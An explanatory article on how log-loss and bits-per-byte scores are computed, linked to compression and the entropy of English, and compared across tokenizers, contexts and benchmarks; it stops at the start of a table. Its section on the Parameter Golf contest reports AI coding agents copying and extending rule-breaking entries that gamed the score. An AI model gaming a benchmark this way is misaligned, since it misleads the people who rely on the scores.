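# What bits-per-byte and log-loss scores reveal about language model capabilities

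## What do log-loss and bits per byte measure?

Log-loss and bits per byte measure how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program, now nearly always a large neural network, that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. After "the capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over many other continuations. To score a model, an evaluator runs it over an existing text and records the probability it gave at each step to what actually came next. Log-loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Bits per byte expresses the same quantity as a compressed file size, in bits per byte of the original text. Lower scores are better on both measures.

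Developers train language models by minimising log-loss, so the score directly measures what training improves. Computing it requires only text, not exam questions, an answer key or a grader. Models with a lower loss also tend to do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so many researchers treat the score as a rough gauge of general ability. How far that is justified depends on what the score includes.

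### From probabilities to a score

Language models predict text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed list. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses models including OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose tokenizer has a list of 100,278 tokens. On ordinary web text, one of these tokens covers 4.79 characters on average. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token on the list, and these probabilities add up to 1.

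The probability a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token, conditional on the tokens before it. This product is extremely small for a page of prose, so evaluators take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprisal, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.443 bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit.

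If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/32, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 5 bits, or 8 bits in total. Log-loss (also known as cross-entropy loss) is the average surprisal, here 8/3 or 2.67 bits per token, or 1.85 nats. More than half of the total comes from the least probable token. Improbable tokens typically have this large an effect on log-loss. A token with a probability of 1/1000 adds about 10 bits, as much as ten tokens with a probability of 1/2.

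Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. In the example it is 2^(8/3), or about 6.3, which means the loss is the same as if the model had faced 6.3 equally likely options at every step. The inverse of perplexity is easy to mistake for the share of guesses that would be right. If two options have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model assigns exactly those, its perplexity is about 1.65. The inverse of that is 0.61, but always guessing the likelier option would be right 80% of the time.

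Bits per byte divides the same total by the length of the text in bytes. A byte is eight bits of storage. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, and letters in most other scripts take two or more. If the three tokens in the example take up 12 bytes, the model's score is 8/12, or 0.67 bits per byte. The length in bytes does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the text, so bits per byte is the usual unit for comparing models with different tokenizers.

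A byte is 8 bits, so 0.67 bits per byte is one twelfth of the original size. Some papers report this fraction directly, including *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), which gives it as a percentage. It scored 80 models on text published in July 2026, with 500 samples in each of 14 categories. Gemma-4-31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts), had the lowest percentages for English prose: 6.98% for encyclopedia articles, 7.46% for news and 9.17% for fiction. Multiplied by 8, these are about 0.56, 0.60 and 0.73 bits per byte. On C++ source code the same model reached 3.16%, or 0.25 bits per byte. A score depends on the text as well as the model, so a figure quoted without its text means little.

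All 80 models were base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model through post-training, which uses example conversations and rewards for good answers. Post-training shifts the model's probabilities away from what people write in general and towards what an assistant should reply. Tan and colleagues restrict their method to base models because, they say, the compression rate does not capture the instruction-following abilities that come from post-training. The chatbot the public uses is therefore usually a different model from the one whose loss was measured.

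### Why a predictor is also a compressor

A model that predicts text can be used to compress text without losing a character, and the compressed file will be almost exactly as long as the total surprisal. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the method, arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s.

The coder represents a whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. It begins with the full interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. It keeps the share of the token that occurred and discards the rest. Then it asks the model for the probabilities of the second token, divides the remaining interval in the same way, and goes on until the text ends. For the three tokens above, the steps might run like this:

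| Token | Probability | Interval that remains | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| first | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| second | 1/4 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 1/8 |
| third | 1/32 | 69/256 to 70/256 | 1/256 |

The final width is the product of the three probabilities, which is the model's probability for the whole text. Eight binary digits are enough to number 256 slots of this width, starting from zero. The sender transmits the slot number, 69, as 01000101, which takes exactly 8 bits. A more probable text leaves a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to identify.

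The receiver must have the same model. It computes the same probabilities for the first token, lays out the same shares, and finds which token's share contains 69/256. It then uses that token to compute the probabilities for the second, and recovers the rest of the text in the same way. The last interval usually does not line up with the binary slots as neatly as it does here, but this adds less than two bits for the entire text, and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic are negligible. The length of the file therefore depends almost entirely on how good the predictions are, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) also notes. Evaluators usually add up the surprisals and report the length that the file would have, without running the coder.

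Conversely, any compressor can be used as a predictor, by treating a continuation as more probable the fewer bits it adds to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a standard compression program, to generate text this way. The output was mostly gibberish, as one would expect from a program that detects little beyond repeated strings.

This account leaves out the size of the receiver's copy of the model. Delétang and colleagues computed the score with and without it on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from March 2006. Gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size. Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.3% without counting the model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, those weights take up 140 gigabytes, and including them brought the total to 14,008% of the original size. A network with only 3.2 million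 parameters, which they had trained on the first tenth of the same file, scored 17.0% without its weights and 17.7% with them, so it did better than Chinchilla once the weights were counted.

In the strict sense, compression counts the model's weights as part of the compressed size, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges, because nobody can recover the text without them. This full count measures how briefly one can describe a particular file from scratch. Ordinary log-loss leaves out the weights and measures how well a finished model predicts further text. Because the weights have a fixed size, their share per byte shrinks towards zero as the amount of text grows, although Delétang and colleagues estimate that a large model must compress terabytes of text before it saves more space than its weights take up.

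Because the compressed size leaves out the model's weights, a model that had memorised the test file would compress it to almost nothing, even though its parameters stored the whole file. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% result may partly reflect memorisation. Careful evaluators therefore score models on text from after the training period. Tan and colleagues collect fresh text for each round of their benchmark, but they still cannot rule out that a model's training data contained copies of the same content.

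### The entropy floor and the excess loss

No model can bring the loss to zero on new text, because writers have real choices. After "she opened the door and saw", many continuations are reasonable, and nothing in the preceding text settles which one will come. To separate this unpredictability from the model's own shortcomings, suppose that there is a true probability p(w) that the next token is w, in the sense of how often writers would continue the given text with w. Let q(w) be the model's probability. Averaged over what writers do, the loss at this position is

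expected loss = Σ p(w) · log₂ (1/q(w)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. The logarithm splits into two parts, since 1/q(w) equals 1/p(w) times p(w)/q(w):

expected loss = Σ p(w) · log₂ (1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) · log₂ (p(w)/q(w)).

The first sum is the entropy of the next token. It depends only on p, so it is the same for every model, and it is the lowest possible expected loss. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is the extra loss caused by the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

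The excess is never negative. This follows because the natural logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. In nats, the negative of the excess is Σ p(w) · ln (q(w)/p(w)). Applying the inequality with x = q(w)/p(w) shows that this sum is at most Σ (q(w) − p(w)), which cannot exceed zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The excess is zero only when q equals p for every token.

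A model therefore minimizes its expected loss by giving the true probabilities. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. A forecaster who states 70% has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of the event. The expected loss rises to 1.00 bits for a forecaster who states 50%, 1.10 for one who states 90%, and 2.00 for one who states 99%. A forecaster who always states 100% will have an infinite loss the first time the event doesn't happen.

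Training on log-loss therefore pushes a base model towards calibration, which means that its probabilities match how often the predicted tokens occur. Of all the tokens to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 30%, about 30% come next. Scheibner and colleagues made a related check on four models. They computed the average surprisal each model would have if its probabilities were true, and compared this expected surprisal with its actual surprisal on real text. For three of the models, the two figures agreed closely once the models had plenty of preceding text. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the expected surprisal was consistently lower than the actual surprisal, so its probabilities were on average too confident, even though its loss was about as good as that of the others.

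A calibration check compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Even a fully calibrated model can predict poorly. A program that ignored the context and always assigned each word a probability equal to its overall frequency in English would be well calibrated but have a very high loss. A low loss requires both calibration and sharp distinctions between contexts.

Log-loss splits exactly into floor and excess, but an evaluator can't calculate the split from the score because the data don't include the true probabilities, only the tokens that occurred and the model's probabilities for them. Arora and Goyal (2023) illustrate the difficulty in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* with a classic example, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Human readers take "they" to be the councilmen. If the text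 is followed by a question about who feared violence, the entropy of the answer is therefore zero, and a model that divides its probability evenly between the two groups has a loss of 1 bit, all of it excess. A perfect model also has a loss of 1 bit on the reported result of a fair coin toss, but all of that loss is floor. Because the two losses are identical, only someone who understands the texts can tell which is excess and which is floor.

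Most of the loss is floor, but Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings are reflected in the excess. A small change in the total loss can therefore be a large change in the excess. In a hypothetical example, a new model lowers the loss from 0.60 to 0.57 bits per byte. This removes 30% of the excess if the floor is 0.50, but 10% if the floor is 0.30.

When two models are scored on the same text, the floor is the same for both, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A gap of 0.03 bits per byte is therefore entirely a difference in excess loss, apart from sampling error. How large that gap is relative to the remaining excess loss is still unknown.

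Tan and colleagues estimated the floor by extrapolation. They fitted a curve to the scores of their 80 models, with a term that shrinks as the number of parameters grows and a constant that represents the floor. The constant was 5.33% of raw size, or 0.43 bits per byte, for all 14 categories combined. If this estimate is right, the floor accounts for about four fifths of the loss of a typical 31-billion-parameter model. When they fitted only the 20 models that were best for their size, the constant fell to 5.02%, and they warn that new models may change it again.

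Another reason for caution is that their separate fits give news a slightly higher constant than fiction (6.12% against 6.00%), although models of every size in their results compress news better. Such constants show where the present kind of model seems to level off as it grows, and the entropy of the text may be well below that.

### How unpredictable is English?

People tried to measure the lowest achievable log-loss on English text long before there were models worth scoring. The best-known attempt is *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), in which Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory three years earlier, used people as the predictors. He reasoned that anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without being able to write them down, and that guessing games can reveal that knowledge.

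In the simpler version, a subject guessed a passage letter by letter, with the space as a 27th letter, and learned the right answer after each guess. In one passage, the subject got 89 of 129 characters right (69%), and the errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables. In the fuller version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. Of 102 characters in one sample, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five.

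Shannon saw that the list of guess numbers is a coded form of the text and contains the same information. If the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order, the twin could recover the whole passage from the numbers alone. For example, where the list has a 3, the letter is the twin's third guess. An arithmetic coder works the same way, with a language model in place of the subject and the receiver's copy of the model in place of the twin.

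The frequencies of the guess numbers give limits on the entropy. Write q₁ for the share of letters that the subject got on the first guess, q₂ for the second, and so on up to q₂₇. For an ideal guesser, who always tries the likeliest remaining letter, Shannon proved that the entropy F per letter satisfies

Σ i · (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) · log₂ i ≤ F ≤ Σ qᵢ · log₂ (1/qᵢ).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the guess numbers, computed only from how often each number occurs. It is an upper limit on the information per letter in the text. The left-hand side is the entropy of the most predictable language that could have produced the same frequencies.

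For his main experiment, Shannon took 100 fifteen-letter passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. He added a test in which the subject knew the preceding 100 letters. In that test, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the lower and upper limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. By comparison, each of 27 equally likely symbols would take 4.75 bits to encode.

Shannon had little data. He proved that neither limit can rise as the context grows, but his measured upper limit rises from 2.2 bits with five known letters to 2.8 with six, which he attributed to sampling error. He also expected the entropy to fall further with more than 100 letters of context, and to depend more on the type of text as it fell.

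Guessing is also limited because the order of someone's guesses shows which letter they think is most likely, but not by how much, so a gap between the limits remains even in a long game. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), Cover and King had their subjects bet instead. A subject divides all of his capital over the 27 symbols and receives 27 times whatever he placed on the one that occurs. If he placed a fraction b on it, his capital is multiplied by 27b. Subtracting the average growth per letter in the base-2 logarithm of his capital from log₂ 27 gives the average of log₂ (1/b), which is the log-loss with stakes in place of stated probabilities. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the same distinction between Shannon's subjects, who were asked for their best guess, and a language model, which estimates a probability for every option.

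Shannon's figures also rested on a single subject. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the game on a much larger scale in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019), using paid participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They estimated about 1.22 bits per character, according to *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), whose own experiment gave about 1.20 for Ukrainian. Both studies had trouble with participants who cheated or lost interest, and *Entropy of Ukrainian* predicts that better measurements will give lower values.

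Language models can now do the gambler's job on far more text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 nats (3.69 bits) per token on 925 stories from Reddit. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, consistent with the traditional figure of about 1 bit. The loss was lower for children's stories and higher for modern poetry. The Reddit collection has been public since 2018, so the model's training data may have included some of these stories, which would make the Reddit estimate too low.

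Scheibner and colleagues extended Shannon's game beyond 100 letters, using four models on web text and averaging over 30,000 passages for each. At 100 characters of context, the models' losses lay within Shannon's limits. The losses kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, partly because a growing share of tokens became almost certain as the models saw more of the document. Loss on poems was higher and seemed to reach a plateau. The experiment could not show whether such differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data.

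All these model-based figures are upper limits on the entropy, since a model's expected loss is the entropy plus an excess of unknown size. The limit has fallen as models have improved. Gemma-4-31B scores 0.73 bits per byte on new fiction, which is in the lower part of Shannon's range (a byte of English is nearly always one character), and 0.56 on encyclopedia articles, which is below the range. This doesn't contradict Shannon's lower limit of 0.6, which applied to one book, in an alphabet without capitals or punctuation, with 100 letters of context. The model had up to 3,584 tokens of an article as context.

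## When can the scores of two models be compared?

Two models' scores can be compared fairly if both models predicted the same text, with the same amount of preceding text, and neither was trained on it. Losses per token must first be converted to a common unit, such as bits per byte, because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

### Converting loss per token to bits per byte

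Training software usually reports log-loss in nats per token. The conversion to bits per byte is

BPB = (loss per token in nats / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes).

Dividing a model's loss in nats per token by ln 2 converts it to bits per token, and multiplying by the number of tokens per byte converts that to bits per byte. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, gave this formula in their guidelines for testing models on the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text they had assembled for training. They preferred bytes to characters because what counts as one character is ambiguous in Unicode, the standard catalogue of letters and symbols. For example, "é" can be a single symbol or an "e" followed by an accent. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the Pile has 0.29335 tokens per byte, or about 3.4 bytes per token.

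Converting loss per token to bits per byte can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.00 nats per token and its tokens average 4.4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 1.80 nats per token and its tokens average 3.6 bytes. B has the lower loss per token, but A has the lower loss per byte, at 0.656 bits compared with 0.721 for B. B's tokens are shorter and therefore easier to predict, but B has to predict more of them. On 1,000 bytes of text, A makes about 227 predictions with a total loss of 656 bits, and B makes about 278 with a total loss of 721 bits.

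Taylor and McCoy found reversals of this kind among released models. They scored 18 models on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles, which Mixtral's tokenizer splits into 328,704 tokens and Gemma's into 294,912. Mixtral 8x7B appeared clearly better, with a perplexity of 4.10 per token compared with 4.74 for Gemma 3 27B. Taylor and McCoy then divided each model's total surprisal by the same number of tokens, the 288,768 that Llama 3's tokenizer produces. This put Gemma ahead, with a perplexity of 4.90 compared with 4.99 for Mixtral. For a fixed text, this adjustment always gives the same ranking as bits per byte.

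### What the tokenizer still changes

Wang, Luo and colleagues point out in *Byte Language Models* (2026) that the choice of tokenizer does not affect a text's entropy if the original text can always be recovered from the tokens. The entropy floor in bits per byte is then the same however many tokens there are. Three of the tokenizers in Meister's *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, did not meet this condition because they lacked some of the 256 possible byte values. The text the affected models predicted therefore differed slightly from the text whose bytes the evaluator counted, which shifted their bits per byte on code.

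Most strings also have several possible tokenizations, which complicates comparisons. A tokenizer might always cut "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", although its list also contains "unh" and "appy". The model gives some probability to both versions, and its true probability for the string is the sum. Evaluators normally count only the version that the tokenizer produces, so they slightly overstate the surprisal. If that version has a probability of 1/1000 and the alternative has 1/4000, the usual method gives 9.97 bits, but the correct figure is 9.64. Adding up all the alternatives takes a lot of computation, as Taylor and McCoy note, and few evaluators do it. Models that predict single bytes avoid this problem because each string has only one byte sequence.

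The tokenizer also affects the score before the network has learned anything. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models, which give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token takes log₂ V bits to encode, so the model scores log₂ V × (tokens / bytes) bits per byte. If V is 32,768 and the tokens in the text average 4 bytes each, the score is 15/4, or 3.75. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 256 possible bytes would score 8.

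The untrained model scores below 8 bits per byte because its tokenizer already reflects which strings are common. Byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build a tokenizer, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the untrained score on English web text was lowest with a list of about 24,000 tokens. The best size was 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. The untrained scores for two existing tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

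Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two networks of about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, one predicting bytes and the other predicting tokens from a list of 8,000. If they guessed evenly, the byte model would score 8 bits per byte and the token model about 3.8. The token model led by 0.113 bits per byte after 2 billion bytes of training, and by 0.048 after 10 billion (0.916 against 0.963). Training therefore removed nearly all of the tokenizer's head start here, although these figures can't show how much of the last 0.048 is due to that head start.

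Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no score can have three desirable properties at once: only the true probabilities get the best expected score, two models whose probabilities agree on every text get the same score, and all untrained models tie. Suppose two untrained models give texts different probabilities, and the text really follows the probabilities of model 1. A network with model 1's tokenizer could be trained to copy model 2's probabilities. This copy must score worse than model 1, because its probabilities are not the true ones, and the same as model 2, because their probabilities agree. Model 2 therefore scores worse than model 1, so the untrained models do not tie.

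Untrained models with different tokenizers can get different scores in bits per byte, because it measures how well a tokenizer and a network together predict text. This is the right quantity for comparing finished systems. To measure how much the network itself has learned, a researcher might subtract a baseline for each tokenizer. Unigram-normalised loss does this by subtracting the loss of a program that predicts tokens using only their frequencies. The result is still a loss per token, so it depends on token length.

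Unigram-normalised loss and bits per character can disagree about which tokenizer is best. In 2024, Tao and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.989 between the two measures across their models. Schaeffer and Koyejo re-analysed the 56 runs and found that the correlation came from mixing models of different sizes, since larger models do better on both measures. After they removed the average for each size, the correlation was 0.057. Bits per character was lowest at every model size with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, while unigram-normalised loss was lowest with vocabularies between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens.

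A gap in bits per byte is also weak evidence of which design is better unless one knows what the two models had in common, such as parameter count or training computation. Wang and colleagues found that byte models scored lower than token models with the same number of parameters, but higher than token models trained with the same amount of computation. Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* that a byte model needs 7.9 times as much training computation as a token model to reach 1.0 bits per byte, and 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8.

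### Context windows and counting errors

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so an evaluator has to cut long documents into windows. If the windows don't overlap, the model predicts the first tokens of each one with almost no context. To avoid this, evaluators often overlap the windows, moving each one forward by a fixed distance, the stride, and scoring only the tokens they have not scored before. With windows of 2,000 tokens and a stride of 500, every scored token after the first window has at least 1,500 tokens of context. Without overlap, the average is about 1,000. Loss falls as context grows, so the same model can get different scores with different windows and strides.

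In Maliyawala and Lisal's experiment, this choice determined which model scored better on source code. They trained the token model on sequences of 512 tokens, which cover only about 900 bytes of code, and the byte model on sequences of 2,048 bytes. They then scored both models' predictions of code in three ways. The gaps below are the token model's score minus the byte model's, so a negative gap means the token model scored better.

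| Context | Token model (BPB) | Byte model (BPB) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preceding text for both, about 900 bytes | 0.600 | 0.656 | −0.056 |
| Each model's own training length | – | – | +0.024 |
| Fixed windows of 2,048 bytes | 0.843 | 0.669 | +0.174 |

With 2,048-byte windows, the token model had to read sequences more than twice as long as any in its training, and its predictions got much worse. Maliyawala and Lisal therefore treat the comparison with identical context as the main one, though they note that it may disadvantage the byte model, which trained on longer sequences. They ran each model only once, so the result is weak evidence about byte models in general, but the effect of the windows is clear. Lee and colleagues instead set the lengths in advance to cover about the same amount of text, with 8,192 bytes for byte models and 1,792 tokens for token models.

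Evaluators also handle document boundaries differently. Gao and colleagues scored each document separately, while the common practice at the time was to join all documents into one long text. In a joined text, the context for the start of a document comes from an unrelated document.

Special tokens, such as the marker for the beginning of a document, correspond to no bytes of text. An evaluator who includes their surprisal penalizes the model for predicting something that isn't in the text. The program nanochat, a small open system for training chat models, counts special tokens as zero bytes and excludes their surprisal from the total. Models also differ at the first position. Some predict the first byte from a learned starting state, while others need a token to start from, so the evaluator doesn't score the first token for those models. When Maliyawala and Lisal corrected for this difference,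 the gap between their models changed by at most 0.001 bits per byte.

They made larger mistakes elsewhere and published a list of them. One internal program divided the loss by ln 2 but not by the bytes per token, which gave 3.20 "bits per byte" for a model whose real score was below 1. Another counted the bytes of a slightly different string from the one it had scored, and reported 0.9792 instead of 0.9774. Averaging per-token scores can also give the wrong result. If a one-byte token and a seven-byte token each take 4 bits to encode, the text takes 8 bits for 8 bytes, or 1.0 bits per byte, but the simple average of the two tokens' scores is 2.29. Wang and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's score by its length in bytes.

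### Different languages and different kinds of text

Bits-per-byte scores in different languages are not comparable because characters take different numbers of bytes. In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian or Ukrainian letter takes two, and most Hindi and Chinese characters take three. The guessing experiments with human subjects gave about 1.2 bits per character for both English and Ukrainian, which is about 1.2 bits per byte for English but between 0.6 and 0.7 for Ukrainian. A model that predicted both languages equally well would therefore appear almost twice as good at Ukrainian. Two models' scores can still be compared on the same Ukrainian text.

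Within one language, the entropy floor differs between kinds of text, so a higher score on court opinions than on web pages doesn't show that a model is worse at law. Gao and colleagues wanted to find out where GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, was weak, and they used a second model as a reference. This was a smaller network of the GPT-2 type that they had trained on the Pile itself, so it had practised on every kind of text in the collection. For each kind of text they computed

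Δ is the difference between GPT-3's loss on this text and its loss on web text, minus the same difference for the reference model.

Suppose GPT-3's loss is 0.10 higher on court opinions than on web text, while the reference model's loss is 0.02 lower. Then Δ is 0.12, which suggests that GPT-3 is relatively weak on court opinions. The floors cancel because both models predict the same texts. However, if the reference model were also weak on court opinions, GPT-3 would look better there. The same method can compare a model's performance on any two subjects, given a suitable reference model.

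### Test text in the training data

Even a small amount of memorised test text can distort a comparison. Suppose a model scores 0.70 bits per byte on new text, but has memorised 2% of a test set and scores 0.05 on that part. Its overall score is then 0.687. The drop of 0.013 could easily decide which of two models ranks higher, although the model is no better at predicting new text.

Developers often set aside part of their own dataset as a test set. This prevents direct training on that part, but copies of its text may remain in the training data. Gao and colleagues set aside a random 0.1% of the Pile for testing and another 0.1% for validation (checking a model during development). They had removed duplicate documents, but warned that some could still appear in both the training and test parts. The Pile has also been public for years, and much of it came from websites and archives that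 other developers use. A recent model may therefore have trained on the test text, so a low score on it is weak evidence that the model predicts well.

Testing on newer text, as Tan and colleagues do, avoids most of this problem, but new documents can still contain old passages, such as quotations, software licences and republished articles. A model whose training data ends in 2026 also has an advantage in predicting new text over one whose data ends in 2024, because its data includes more recent names and events. This advantage comes from the date of the data and is not evidence that the model is better in other ways.

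Comparing models on both old and new text can help detect memorisation. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.03 bits per byte on an old collection of news articles, but trails by 0.01 on articles of the same kind published after both models were trained. Memorisation would then be a likely explanation for A's lead on the old articles.

### How small a difference means anything?

For two finished models, the main statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of test documents. The standard error of a model's average loss is s/√n, where n is the number of documents and s is the standard deviation of their losses. The uncertainty in the gap between two models is usually smaller, because documents that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Maliyawala and Lisal estimated the uncertainty in the gap by drawing random samples from their test documents 10,000 times and recomputing the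 gap for each sample. Their overall gap was 0.048 bits per byte, with a 95% interval of 0.045 to 0.051.

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, which adds uncertainty to comparisons between training methods. Each run starts from random parameters and usually reads the training documents in a random order. Several groups have measured the effect by repeating runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine these choices. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) and *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) each report the spread for a single configuration, the last of them as perplexity. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) combines five runs of one configuration with two runs of each of 15 others.

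| Source | Model | Standard deviation, nats per token | In bits per byte, at 4.4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.0027 | 0.0009 |
| *Three-Phase Transformer* | 5.5 million parameters | 0.0033 | 0.0011 |
| *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* | small models, 16 configurations | 0.0036 | 0.0012 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | 0.0082 | 0.0027 |

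The difference between two single runs varies more than either run does, by a factor of √2 if the runs are independent. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte, chance alone will often produce gaps of 0.001 or 0.002 between two runs of the same method, and occasionally 0.003. A gap of 0.002 between single runs is therefore almost no evidence that two methods differ. In the noisiest case in the table, chance could occasionally produce a gap of nearly 0.008, which is still far below 0.03.

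Changing either the initial parameters or the order of the data produces almost as much noise in the loss as changing both. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was 0.0076 nats when only the initial parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Even a small disturbance early in training apparently leads to most of the variation. Unstable training adds more. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found very little variation across five runs of models with 111 million parameters, except when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was held constant at the highest values. At those settings, the loss sometimes jumped during training, and some runs never fully recovered.

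All these models are small, and repeating the training of a large one is usually too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests instead measuring how much the score fluctuates between the last few saved versions of a single run. This takes little extra compute, but it is only a proxy for the variation between separate runs.

### Published scores and attempts to game them

Published scores in bits per byte come from many different test texts, so they do not form a single ranking. Wang and colleagues, for example, use a validation set of 18,523 documents from OLMo 3, an open model family. The scores still give a sense of scale. Maliyawala and Lisal's token model scores 0.92 on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and the much larger Gemma-4-31B scores 0.56 to 0.73 on English prose. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training a token model to reach 1.0 bits per byte takes about 3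 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and reaching 0.8 takes about 40 times as many, or 1.2 × 10²¹.

The largest public contest scored by bits per byte was Parameter Golf, which OpenAI ran in 2026. Participants competed for the lowest score on a fixed set of web text. The model and training code together could take up at most 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100s, a type of AI processor. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. The best accepted score fell from 1.224 to 1.058, mostly through many small improvements, few of which lowered it by more than 1%.

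The contest allowed any tokenizer and any sequence length, and the organisers encouraged creative ways of evaluating a model, according to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a page of answers for participants. The connection with compression gives a test of whether such a method is legitimate. A receiver who has the program and the text so far must be able to compute the same probabilities for the next token, and those probabilities must add up to 1. Otherwise the score is not the length of any file from which the receiver could recover the text.

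Some unusual methods pass this test. One accepted entry scored a piece of a document, trained the model further on that piece, and then scored the next. The receiver could do the same training, because it would already have decoded the piece. Another entry used a tokenizer that replaced capital letters with lower-case letters and special markers. This changed the number of bytes in the text, so the entry's author divided by a separate count of the original bytes.

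Other entries processed the test text twice, collecting statistics on the first pass and using them to predict the same text on the second. Their reported scores were around 0.1 bits per byte, several times lower than those of models thousands of times larger. A reviewer objected that the second pass used information about the tokens it was predicting. A receiver would not have that information before decoding the text, so these scores do not measure prediction.

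Maio's *Return to the Competition* describes a method that adjusted 1,536 extra parameters to fit each stretch of 96 tokens. With 64 adjustment steps, a model of 27 million parameters reached 0.66 bits per byte. If the 96 tokens are the ones being scored, a receiver would need the adjusted parameters before it could decode them. Sending 16 parameters per token would take 16 bits per token even at one bit each. At the contest's starting score of 1.22 bits per byte, a 4-byte token takes about 5 bits without any adjustment, so counting the parameters would eliminate the apparent saving.

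Most participants used AI coding agents. OpenAI reports that when an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. On some days hundreds of submissions arrived, more than people could inspect, so OpenAI built an automated reviewer to flag entries for human attention.

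## How closely do the scores track benchmark results?

A benchmark here is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Across models that differ widely in loss, lower loss goes with higher benchmark scores closely enough to predict a model's average score to within a few percentage points. The relation is much weaker among models with similar losses, and it also depends on which text the evaluator uses to measure loss.

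### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

The best-known evidence comes from *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, which compares 31 public base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen are general models from nine series, nine specialise in code and three in mathematics. The researchers collected separate text for each of three abilities: 131 million characters of web pages for knowledge and common sense, 98 million of Python code from GitHub for programming, and 101 million of mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They used the newest text available, from June to October 2023, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it.

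They measured the loss in bits per character, which for English text and code is almost the same as bits per byte. Every model read the text with a stride of 512 tokens in windows of 1,900 tokens, long enough to fit every benchmark question. Without this shared limit, models that can read longer texts would have gained an advantage in compression that the benchmarks could not reflect.

The researchers then compared losses and benchmark scores using the Pearson correlation, which is −1 if the points lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

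| Benchmark | Task | Text for the loss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
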